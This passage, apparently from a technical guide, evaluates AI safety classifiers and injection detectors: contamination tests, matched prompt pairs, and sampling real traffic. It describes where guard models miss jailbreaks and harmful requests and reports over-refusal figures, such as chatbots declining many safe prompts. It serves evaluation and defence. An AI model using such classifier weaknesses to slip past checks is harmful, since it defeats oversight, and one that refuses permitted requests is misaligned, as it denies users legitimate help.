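| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
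| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 22% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 24% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% | 46% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard's drop does not shrink. It caught 91% of the harmful public prompts and 29% of the harmful new ones, a fall of 62 points. The assumption about the ten benign prompts makes little difference here. If Qwen3Guard had wrongly flagged all ten, its detection rates would be 90% and 36%, still a fall of more than 50 points. Under the same extreme assumption, Llama-Guard-3-8B would have caught a slightly larger share of the harmful new prompts than of the public ones.

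Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, also in the table, is a better candidate for a buyer who expects attacks like these. It caught almost as many of the new prompts as the smaller Granite-Guardian model and wrongly flagged only 12% of benign prompts across both sets.

The sources listed in Young's paper add up to 1,545 prompts, but the paper gives the total as 1,445. The difference is 100 benign prompts, and the overall accuracies match only the lower total. JailbreakBench supplies 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, but the paper's breakdown of errors includes only 100 from that source. Most likely, the results leave out its benign half. If so, all the public benign prompts are everyday conversation from OpenAssistant, and the false-positive rates do not cover harmless questions on sensitive topics.

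### Four explanations for a drop

Qwen3Guard's 62-point drop could have at least four causes. The model may have seen the public prompts in training (contamination), or it may have learned the typical style of such prompts without having seen these particular ones. The new prompts may be harder, or Young's policy may differ from the one the model learned. Each cause needs a different follow-up test.

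| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Reword public and new prompts in the same way, keeping each request the same | Detection falls more on the reworded public prompts than on the reworded new ones |
| Learned style | Write each new request both in the public set's style and in other styles | The classifier catches the public-style version and misses the others |
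| Harder prompts | Run classifiers that cannot have seen either set | They do worse on the new prompts too |
| Different policy | Relabel both sets under the classifier's own policy | Many of the "missed" prompts turn out to be benign |

Young did not run these tests, and acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination. The paper does contain some evidence on the other explanations.

A difference in policy almost certainly plays a part. Young's harmful prompts include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, a student's request for the symptoms of common poisons, and a customer's request for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Many people would call these harmless. Young reports near-perfect agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89), but annotators can agree with each other while applying a different policy from the guard model's.

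Still, disputed labels cannot easily explain the whole drop. Qwen3Guard flagged about 39 of the 135 new prompts. For those 39 to make up 91% of the truly harmful prompts, only 43 of the 135 could be truly harmful. Young would have had to mislabel the other 92 as harmful, more than two thirds of the set.

The policies also differ on jailbreaks. Around 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts are jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for prompts that explicitly try to override a model's instructions, so the classifier can flag them without judging the request inside them. Few of Young's printed examples from the new set contain such an attempt. Llama-Guard-3-8B's low score on Young's public set fits Fomin's finding that LlamaGuard missed most jailbreaks.

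Young does not report whether Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", counted as a flag. On Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, counting it as a flag raised the 4-billion-parameter version's detection rate from 46.75% to 83.97% and moved it from tenth place to first. Prompts such as a question about poisons for a toxicology exam might get this label, so part of Qwen3Guard's low score on the new prompts may come from how Young's program handled the label.

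The new prompts are also probably harder. Young designed many of them to hide a harmful purpose behind a plausible professional one, and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed. All nine models had lower detection rates on the new prompts, although for two the difference is within the margin of error. Corporate requests were the hardest, and the best model caught only a quarter of them.

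There is also some reason to suspect that Qwen3Guard learned the style of its training prompts. To generate harmful prompts, its developers told a language model to include specific keywords, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives. They also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pairing should stop Qwen3Guard from treating "make" as a sign of danger, but it may also teach it to rely on alarming nouns, which most of Young's printed examples don't contain.

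Across seven wordings of the guard model's instructions, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Young also interprets this stability as evidence that Qwen3Guard understands harm rather than matching patterns. But the experiment varied only the instructions, so Qwen3Guard could still be very sensitive to the wording of the prompts it judges.

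Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, which were available well before its release in 2025. But detection rates can differ just as much between two public datasets. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 54.5% of the 154 from StrongREJECT, another public set of forbidden requests. WildGuard caught every prompt in both. A gap between a public and a private set is therefore not by itself a sign that a model memorised the public one.

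### A perfect score and a zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop. They compared their small detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, also called GuardNet, with existing detectors on two test sets. One is a private set of 50 prompts that a language model wrote for the project, and the other is JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on the private set and 0.000 on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues call this evidence of memorisation and describe the detector as failing on attacks published after its release.

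The dates do not clearly support this. Protect AI's *Changelog* shows that the company's software was already using the detector on 23 April 2024. *JailbreakBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, came out the same month. Some of the benchmark's requests are older, because they come from AdvBench and HarmBench, as *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes.

The more serious problem is that the detector is not meant to catch requests like JailbreakBench's. One of them asks for a business plan for a fake charity, which is harmful but does not try to override a developer's instructions, as an injection does. The model card warns that the detector does not detect jailbreaks. According to Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard*, the company deliberately removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it thinks a separate classifier should handle them. JailbreakBench's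 requests are even further from the detector's target than jailbreaks are, since they are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak text around them.

None of the 200 prompts is an injection by the detector's definition. The detector flagged none of the harmful prompts and 1% of the benign ones, so it was right on 199 of 200. The 0% rate on harmful prompts is a good reason not to use this detector alone against harmful requests, but it can't show whether the detector memorised injections.

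The perfect score is not good evidence of memorisation either. The detector cannot have trained on the 50 private prompts unless the language model that wrote them repeated attacks from public datasets. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened, which is a reason to have people write a private test set. But the prompts may also be easy to recognise. The detector even caught some jailbreaks in the set, perhaps because they used stock phrases that also occur in injections. With only 50 prompts, a classifier that misclassifies 5% of prompts would have about an 8% chance of a perfect score.

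A more relevant test would use injections that the detector did not train on. Protect AI reports an accuracy of 99.93% on its own evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from other datasets. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from false positives, since the detection rate only fell from 99.94% to 99.74%. These are the vendor's own figures, and the other datasets may share a style with the training data, but the results do not suggest that the detector only recognises attacks it has seen.

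The comparison with GuardNet also has a statistical flaw. The JailbreakBench scores are supposed to be each detector's highest F1 at any threshold. On a set that is half harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. No detector with an adjustable threshold can have a maximum F1 below that, so the reported 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold. GuardNet's score is 0.714, less than 0.05 above the score for flagging everything. Its threshold was chosen on the same 200 prompts, and at that threshold it flagged 53% of the benign ones.

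The AUCs allow a fairer comparison, with 0.747 for GuardNet and 0.600 for Protect AI's detector. GuardNet seems better at separating harmful from benign requests, but by much less than the scores of 0.714 and 0.000 suggest.

### Looking for contamination in a classifier's outputs

Some of the methods that Young cites for detecting contamination need more than a classifier's verdicts. One measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that the model will better predict text from its training data. A buyer can try this with a guard model whose weights are public, but it may miss contamination if the developer trained the model to predict only the verdict and not the prompt itself. A hosted classifier usually returns just a label or a score, so the buyer has to rely on indirect tests.

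One such test is to reword public prompts while keeping the request and the label the same. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the original harmful prompts and 80% of the reworded ones. The 15-point drop may mean that the classifier memorised the originals or that the new wording is harder to classify. To distinguish between these explanations, testers need a control group of prompts written in a similar style after the classifier's release. They reword these prompts in the same way. If detection falls by five points in the control group, the other ten points are evidence that the classifier was trained on the public prompts or very similar ones.

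Mistakes in the public labels can also help show whether a classifier has learned from the dataset. Suppose relabelling turns up 40 prompts with clearly wrong labels. A classifier that has never seen the dataset and judges such prompts correctly 90% of the time should agree with about four of the wrong labels. If it agrees with 25, it has probably learned from those labels or from a source with the same mistakes, such as training data labelled by the same model. Agreement therefore does not prove that the classifier trained on the test set. Running several other classifiers on the same 40 prompts can help identify ambiguous prompts, which may mislead all of them.

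If a dataset's authors add prompts over time, testers can make a third comparison, between the classifier's scores on prompts from before its release and on prompts from after it. This works only if the authors keep the same method and policy, and if the vendor has not updated the classifier in the meantime. Testers should therefore record the classifier's version and the date of every run.

None of these tests can show that a classifier is free of contamination. If the developer trained it on many rewordings of the public prompts, rewording them again would hardly lower the score. But a low detection rate on private prompts based on the buyer's own policy is enough reason to reject a classifier, even if the buyer doesn't know why its public score is high.

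## Testing with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect

A newly written test set can differ from a public one in topic, style, difficulty and policy at once, which makes a drop in the score hard to explain. To make a matched pair, the tester edits a prompt in only one respect. The tester then runs the classifier on both versions, and any difference between the verdicts must come from the edit.

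One kind of edit changes the label but keeps the form, so "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". A classifier that relies on content should change its output, while one that reacts to "How to make a" will not. The other kind keeps the label but changes the form, for instance by turning the bomb question into a command or putting it inside a role play, and the output should stay the same. A test needs both kinds, because a classifier that flags everything gets every harmful pair of the second kind right and every pair of the first kind wrong.

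The method has a long history in linguistics. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, adapted it to test sets for language models. Their "contrast set" is a group of small edits around one test example, most of which change its label. (Gardner also led the later work on the z-test for words.)

### Building and scoring pairs

For safety prompts, a reasonable procedure is:

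1. Draw prompts from the test set, half of them harmful and half benign. Otherwise traces of the editing could mark the benign members, as they may in POLY-GUARD.
2. Choose one respect to change. To change the label, replace as few words as possible. To change the form, pick one feature, such as length, spelling or question versus command.
3. Check that the result is natural English. "How to make a bread" is not, and a classifier could treat the slip as a clue.
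4. Check the labels as in a relabelling audit, keeping the two members of each pair apart. Repair or discard any pair whose labels did not come out as planned.
5. Finish writing before running the classifier. Gardner and colleagues warn that people who watch a model's answers while they edit will drift towards that model's peculiar weaknesses.
6. Count a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both members correctly.

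The editing takes a manageable amount of time. For most of the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues extended, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours.

Suppose a classifier gives these verdicts on four pairs.

| Harmful prompt | Verdict | Benign prompt | Verdict | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour? | Flagged | How do I poison the rats in my cellar? | Flagged | Wrong |
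| How do I forge a prescription? | Not flagged | How do I renew a prescription? | Not flagged | Wrong |
| How do I break into my boss's email? | Flagged | How do I log into my work email? | Not flagged | Correct |
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | Flagged | How do I build a pipe organ? | Not flagged | Correct |

The classifier judges six of the eight prompts correctly (75% accuracy), but it judges both prompts correctly in only two of the four pairs (50% pair accuracy). In the other two pairs, the edit did not change its verdict. Tossing a coin for each prompt would get 25% of pairs right on average. A classifier that used only what the two prompts in a pair have in common would get no pairs right, although it would get 50% of prompts right.

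Gardner and colleagues call this score consistency. On film reviews, a fine-tuned BERT model correctly classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions, but got both right in only 77.8% of cases. The researchers also classified reviews themselves, with nobody judging their own edits, and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the task harder for people. A safety test also needs to compare human accuracy on the original and edited prompts. Consistency scores are comparable only between contrast sets of the same size, because sets with more than two members are harder to get entirely right.

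### Probes that flagged harmless rewrites

The best-known use of such edits on safety classifiers is in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which studied probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe was a support-vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes, and its input was the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The malicious prompts came from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the benign ones from collections of everyday instructions such as Alpaca and Dolly. Accuracy was always above 98% when the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts.

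The probes did much worse on malicious prompts from datasets they had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca plus one of two malicious datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Depending on the model and the training set, the probes caught 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They still correctly classified 79% to 95% of the benign prompts in Dolly. Larger models did not help. The better of the two probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 16.7% of AdvBench.

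These drops are far larger than the ones Fomin measured, probably because Fomin's probes were trained on many datasets and these on only two. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe could separate them by classifying questions as malicious, and it would then classify AdvBench's short commands as benign. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for detection rates close to zero. They report accuracy at a fixed threshold and no AUC, so some probes may still have given AdvBench's prompts higher scores than Dolly's.

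They next trained a naive Bayes classifier on the same data. It compares how often malicious and benign training prompts contain each word or short sequence of words (an n-gram), then combines these comparisons into a verdict. It does not use the language model. Within a dataset pair, its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and mostly exceeded 0.95. As with other shallow baselines, this accuracy does not show that the probes use the same words.

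Wang and colleagues tested the probes more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. The earlier example of the bomb and the bread comes from these rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the original sentence pattern. The table shows the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign dataset.

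| Malicious dataset | Model | Accuracy, original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench | Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

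Wang and colleagues report the rewrite results as accuracies, which are easy to misread. The Gemma probe scored 24.4% on the AdvBench rewrites. The correct verdict on a harmless rewrite is "benign", so the probe passed 24.4% of the rewrites and flagged the other 75.6%. One sentence in the paper implies the opposite, that a probe that really detects harm should score lower on the rewrites, but this would be true only if the rewrites still counted as malicious. Wang and colleagues count benign verdicts as correct when they discuss the paraphrases, which confirms the first reading. Pair accuracy for this probe therefore cannot exceed 24.4%, even though it classified 99% of the original data correctly.

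Across all the combinations tested, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites. The 92% comes from JailbreakBench and may result from mislabelled training data. Some of the published percentages for that dataset, such as 13.5%, are possible with 200 prompts but not with 100. Only half of JailbreakBench's 200 prompts are harmful, so the "malicious" training data may have included the benign half. If so, these probes learned to call harmless prompts malicious, with an accuracy of over 98%, because the prompts came from JailbreakBench.

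The quality of the rewrites is uncertain. GPT-4o was told to substitute similar-sounding words, with "bomb" to "book" and "launder money" to "lauder clothes" as examples, and the second example is nonsense. Wang and colleagues report no human check that every rewrite was harmless, so some of the flags may have been correct. But a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should get the same verdict whatever the correct label was, and most of the verdicts changed.

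The study ran the probes on both harmful and harmless prompts in their original form, but only on harmless prompts in paraphrased form. A probe that classifies any prompt with an unfamiliar sentence pattern as harmless would therefore produce the same results as one that uses both form and content. Running the probes on harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way would distinguish the two.

The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as one about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes rely on alarming words as well as sentence patterns.

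### What matched training data would reveal

Wang and colleagues go further and describe superficial pattern-learning as inherent to probing. They tried other layers, two other types of classifier, and models with and without instruction tuning, and the failures persisted. But all of these variations kept the difference in form between the malicious and benign training prompts. When form alone separates the classes almost perfectly, training does little to make a probe use anything else. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, were 94% to 98% accurate within a dataset. The study is good evidence of what probes learn from such data, but it does not show that the model's activations lack information about harm.

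Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was malicious, and the models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset. The authors infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. This may well be true, but the evidence is weak because the test used the original prompts, which naive Bayes also classifies well. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been more informative.

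A direct test would be to train a probe on matched pairs. If every "How to make a bomb" in the training data is paired with a "How to make a bread", the sentence pattern no longer predicts the label. The tester would then try the probe on pairs about new topics, since on familiar ones it could succeed by associating "bomb" with harmful prompts and "bread" with harmless ones. If the probe succeeded on the new topics, that would mean the activations contain usable information about harm. If it failed, the information might be missing or in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

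*CG-Probes* (2026) comes fairly close to this experiment. It trains probes to grade patients' queries on three scales. Real logs contained only 30 queries with the highest safety grade, so a language model rewrote other real queries to supply training examples. The test used real queries graded by clinicians, and the training data excluded these queries and any that clustered with them. On two scales, the probe's agreement with the clinicians (weighted kappa) was 0.65 and 0.81, compared with 0.64 and 0.76 for a 20-billion-parameter guard model and 0.78 and 0.96 between oncologists. On the third scale, where all the training pairs were real queries, the probe did much worse than the guard model (0.58 against 0.83).

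So probes trained partly on rewritten pairs can work on real text. But these probes use embeddings from a text-embedding model instead of a chatbot's activations, and grading patients' queries is a different task from spotting requests for weapons, so the finding may not hold for the probes that Wang and colleagues studied.

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports linear probes for harmful intent with an AUC above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data, so performance does not always drop sharply on held-out data. The probes may still be detecting the form of the prompts rather than their intent, because held-out prompts can share their form with the training prompts.

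Researchers still draw conclusions from unmatched data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a "harm-perception probe" trained on 300 harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI benchmark and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca. The probe's accuracy was about 98% both before and after a kind of training that makes models less safe, and the paper concludes that this training does not impair the model's ability to recognise harmful requests. But because word counts separate Alpaca from collections of harmful prompts so well, the probe might have scored 98% even if that ability had suffered.

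### From HateCheck to FORTRESS

Researchers used contrasting pairs to test hate-speech detectors before chatbots became common. *HateCheck* (2020) has 29 groups of test cases, 18 of them hateful and 11 not. Each non-hateful case is a minimal edit of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Because each group tests one thing, such as slurs or negation, the results show what kind of text a detector misjudges. Adapting the method to other languages takes some work. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) leaves out the groups for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with a second, innocent meaning, because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

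Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to requests in *XSTest*. They wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types and edited them minimally to create unsafe ones. Every prompt is a single English question, so a classifier cannot infer the label from whether a prompt is a question or a command. In six types, each safe prompt has its own unsafe partner. In the four types about discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones, so there are 250 safe prompts but only 200 unsafe ones. Anyone who calculates pair accuracy has to decide how to count prompts that share a partner, for example by treating them as groups of three.

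Röttger and colleagues designed the set to test whether chatbots refuse too much. The original Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to words such as "kill". They acknowledge that some types of prompt are contrived, since few people ask for a fictional character's social security number.

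NotInject tests prompt-injection detectors in a similar way. To build it, Li and Liu (2024, *InjecGuard*) ranked words by frequency in injections and in benign prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher in injections. A language model and three people with security expertise filtered the list, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 benign sentences using these trigger words, such as "ignore". A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three.

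| Detector, 2024 version | NotInject prompts flagged | Other benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Li and Liu compare these results with random guessing, which would flag 50%. But NotInject contains no harmful prompts, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 comes close to perfect, yet it misses more than 70% of attacks. Readers also need the second column to interpret the first. Prompt Guard flagged most benign prompts whether or not they contained trigger words, so its 99.1% is weak evidence that it relies on those words. Protect AI's detector flagged three times as many prompts in NotInject as elsewhere, which is much better evidence of a shortcut.

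Scale AI's *Fortress* presents a benchmark of more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Each is paired with a benign prompt on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to copy it. The benchmark scores chatbots' responses rather than classifiers' verdicts, but a tester could run a classifier on both halves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 13 out of 100 on the adversarial prompts and refused 21% of the benign ones. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a risk score of 55 and refused 1.4%. These figures are separate averages over the two halves, so they do not show how often a model handled both prompts in a pair properly.

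### Results for current guard models

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results on these sets in *Safety Reconstructed*, which compares existing guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard. Besides XSTest and NotInject, they used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

| Guard model | F1 on XSTest | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
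|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94.6 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 90.8 | 19.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 88.8 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.4 | 5.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 86.7 | 19.7% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 85.5 | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 83.4 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 41.2 | 2.0% |

WildGuard has the best score on XSTest, yet it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts in PHTest. The gap may exist because its developers used XSTest's ten types when they generated its training data. ShieldGemma 27B flagged the fewest harmless prompts, but its F1 of 41.2 means that it missed most of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which a test with only harmless prompts would not have shown. Flagging every prompt in XSTest would give an F1 of 61.5.

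Today's general guard models rarely raise false alarms on NotInject. Lek and colleagues argue that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian raise more of them as the number of trigger words in a prompt increases. The pattern is fairly clear for Granite Guardian, which flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of 113 with three. The evidence is weak for the other two, since Qwen3Guard's count rose only from 0 to 4 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3. None of these models is mainly an injection detector, so a word like "ignore" is less likely to trigger a false alarm.

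Lek and colleagues also built matched pairs for classifiers that judge responses. They attached each of 250 safe responses once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one, and asked the guard model to judge only the response, so the correct verdict was "safe" both times. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. The verdicts of ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging responses, barely changed. This fault could go unnoticed on an ordinary benchmark, because unsafe responses mostly follow unsafe prompts.

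### Artefacts in the pairs themselves

A pair of prompts rules out only the clues that both prompts share, so a test needs some pairs that share a sentence pattern and others that share an alarming verb. In the bomb and bread pair, the sentence pattern is the same but the noun differs, so a classifier that only checked a list of dangerous nouns would get both prompts right. XSTest's pairs about killing a person or a Python process use the same verb in both prompts, so a classifier that only checked a list of alarming verbs would get one of the two wrong.

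Many sets match prompts more closely on topic than on form. The Russian development sets of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) pair a prompt about drugs with one about pharmacology, and the two can differ in any other respect. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean-American successor to FORTRESS, describes adversarial prompts that use role play, obfuscation or emotional appeals, and benign partners that share their keywords or topic but have "clearly innocent intent". If the benign prompts do not use the same tactics, a classifier could tell the two kinds apart by flagging role play.

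The procedure for writing the partners can also introduce an artefact. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on pairs with the same topic and vocabulary but opposite intent. Each benign partner takes the viewpoint of a defender or scholar, names four to six real laws, cases or agencies, and ends with a statement that the content must not include operational detail. This statement keeps the benign text from becoming harmful, but a classifier could separate the pairs by reading it alone. If the test pairs came from the same procedure, pair accuracy would be high but nearly useless as a measure of whether the classifier recognises intent.

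A similar problem affects NotInject. Li and Liu report that their own detector, InjecGuard, flagged only 12.7% of the prompts in NotInject. But they trained InjecGuard on 1,000 benign sentences generated by GPT-4o-mini with the same instruction they used for NotInject, so the detector may have learned to recognise that style as benign. Testing it on benign sentences from another source would show how much of the improvement carries over.

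Public pairs also end up in training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 11,035 training prompts under the heading "XSTest unsafe", while the original has 200. For such a classifier, as for Protect AI's detector, a tester has to write new pairs and should run a bag-of-words model on them before use. If each pair has one harmful and one benign prompt, a high score for that model means that the edits have introduced words that predict the label.

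Even a well-made contrast set can show only that a classifier draws the boundary in the wrong place, not that it draws it correctly everywhere else. Gardner and colleagues call this "negative predictive power". XSTest's short questions, for instance, cannot show how a classifier will treat a harmless ten-page document that contains the word "kill".

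## Collecting and labelling a test sample of real prompts

Matched pairs can reveal a fault in a classifier, but not how many users will encounter it, which depends on what people send to the system. A tester therefore also needs real prompts, meaning those that people or programs sent to a working system for their own purposes. Real prompts are hard to obtain, and harmful ones are so rare that choosing which prompts to label matters almost as much as labelling them correctly.

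### Where real prompts come from

The best source of real prompts is the log of the system the classifier will protect, since it has the mix of topics, lengths and languages that the classifier will face. A company that has not launched its product has no log, and companies rarely share their logs with outsiders, so most researchers use other sources.

| Source | Whose prompts | What is missing |
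|---|---|---|
| The system's own log | Its current users | Future users; conversations that the company may not use |
| WildChat | People who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations | People who would not accept that trade |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to public websites for trying out and comparing chatbots | Most business use |
| ToxicChat | Visitors to the Vicuna demo during two weeks in 2023 | Later turns, other languages, "noisy" inputs |
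| Jailbreak collections | People who post their attacks online | Attacks that people keep to themselves; ordinary prompts |
| Gandalf and Mosscap | Players trying to extract a password | Every other purpose |
| LLMail-Inject | Contestants hiding instructions in emails | Ordinary emails |

The people who agree to share their conversations are not a random selection of users. Someone planning a fraud or a lawyer with a confidential file has a reason to refuse. Early adopters may also differ from later users. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample of prompts sent to the Vicuna demo from 30 March to 12 April 2023, when the chatbot was new and many visitors presumably wanted to see whether it would misbehave. About 7% of the prompts were toxic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 3.4%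 of a random sample of OpenAI's production traffic had at least one undesired label. The two papers use different definitions, so the gap is only weak evidence that demo visitors behave differently.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives more direct evidence. Anthropic set the thresholds of two classifier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public log. But on Anthropic's own production traffic, one system refused 0.073%, nearly twice the other's rate of 0.038%.

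Competitions supply many attacks, but the players know that there is a defence, lose nothing if they are caught and can try again at once. They also share a single goal. In Mosscap the goal is to extract a password, which is seldom what an attacker wants from a bank's chatbot. Jailbreak collections are biased differently, towards attacks that people found clever or funny enough to post. Developers of guard models can also train on these posted attacks. Prompts from either source are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't be used to measure a false-positive rate because they include no ordinary prompts, and a detection rate measured on them may not hold for other attackers.

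A system's own log has gaps as well. Anthropic tested its first classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, so the sample does not represent companies that build products on Anthropic's models. If a classifier is already blocking prompts, the log will also contain many retries by the same few people. It is better to draw users or conversations at random and take one prompt from each, so that one person's retries do not fill the harmful half of the sample.

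### Sampling when harm is rare

Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate, a tester would have to label nearly 590,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 examples.

Stratified sampling reduces the labelling work. The tester splits the log into groups, labels a larger share of the prompts in groups where harm is likely, and scales each group's result up to the group's full size. If a group has N prompts and the tester finds k harmful ones among n labelled, the estimated number of harmful prompts in that group is N × k/n.

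Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts in a log:

| | Prompts in the log | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 198 |

The log contains an estimated 598 harmful prompts, of which the classifier flagged 400, so its detection rate is about 67%. Labelling only the flagged prompts would show that 40% of them are harmful, but would not reveal the harmful prompts the classifier missed.

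The 67% is a rough figure because the number of misses is estimated from only four prompts. A 95% confidence interval for 4 in 2,000 runs from about 0.05% to 0.51%, or from 54 to 506 missed prompts in the log. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 88%, before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged group. Labelling mistakes also have a large effect, because each of the four prompts represents 49.5 prompts in the log. If two of them turn out to be harmless, the estimate rises from 67% to 80%, so a second person should check every apparent miss.

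If the 2,000 unflagged prompts had contained no harmful ones, the estimated detection rate would be 100%, but the classifier might still have missed quite a few. If a share p of the unflagged prompts is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident only that p is below 3/n. For n = 2,000 the limit is 0.15%, which allows for up to 149 missed prompts and a detection rate as low as 400/549, or 73%. To show with the same confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%, the tester would have to label about 14,000 unflagged prompts without finding a harmful one.

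It can help to split the unflagged prompts further, for example by running a second, unrelated classifier over the log and labelling many of the prompts that only the second one flags. The first classifier's own scores are a less reliable way to choose which unflagged prompts to label, because a shortcut can lead it to give harmful prompts very low scores. The tester still needs to label a large random sample of the prompts that no tool picks out. If the tester labels only 1,000 of them and finds none harmful, the upper limit on the share of harmful prompts in that group doubles to 0.3%.

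Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar approach to choose training data. They scored half a million production prompts with their existing classifier and selected about 2,000 to label. Some were random, some had high scores in a harm category, and some had scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the selected prompts were undesired, compared with 3.4% in a random selection. The same method works for a test set if the tester records how likely each prompt was to be selected and weights the results accordingly. Without the weights, the tester would overestimate the share of undesired prompts more than tenfold.

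ToxicChat illustrates the risk of not labelling prompts that look harmless. To save work, Lin and colleagues scored 7,599 prompts with Google's Perspective API and treated the 4,668 that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this filter missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, but with so small a sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

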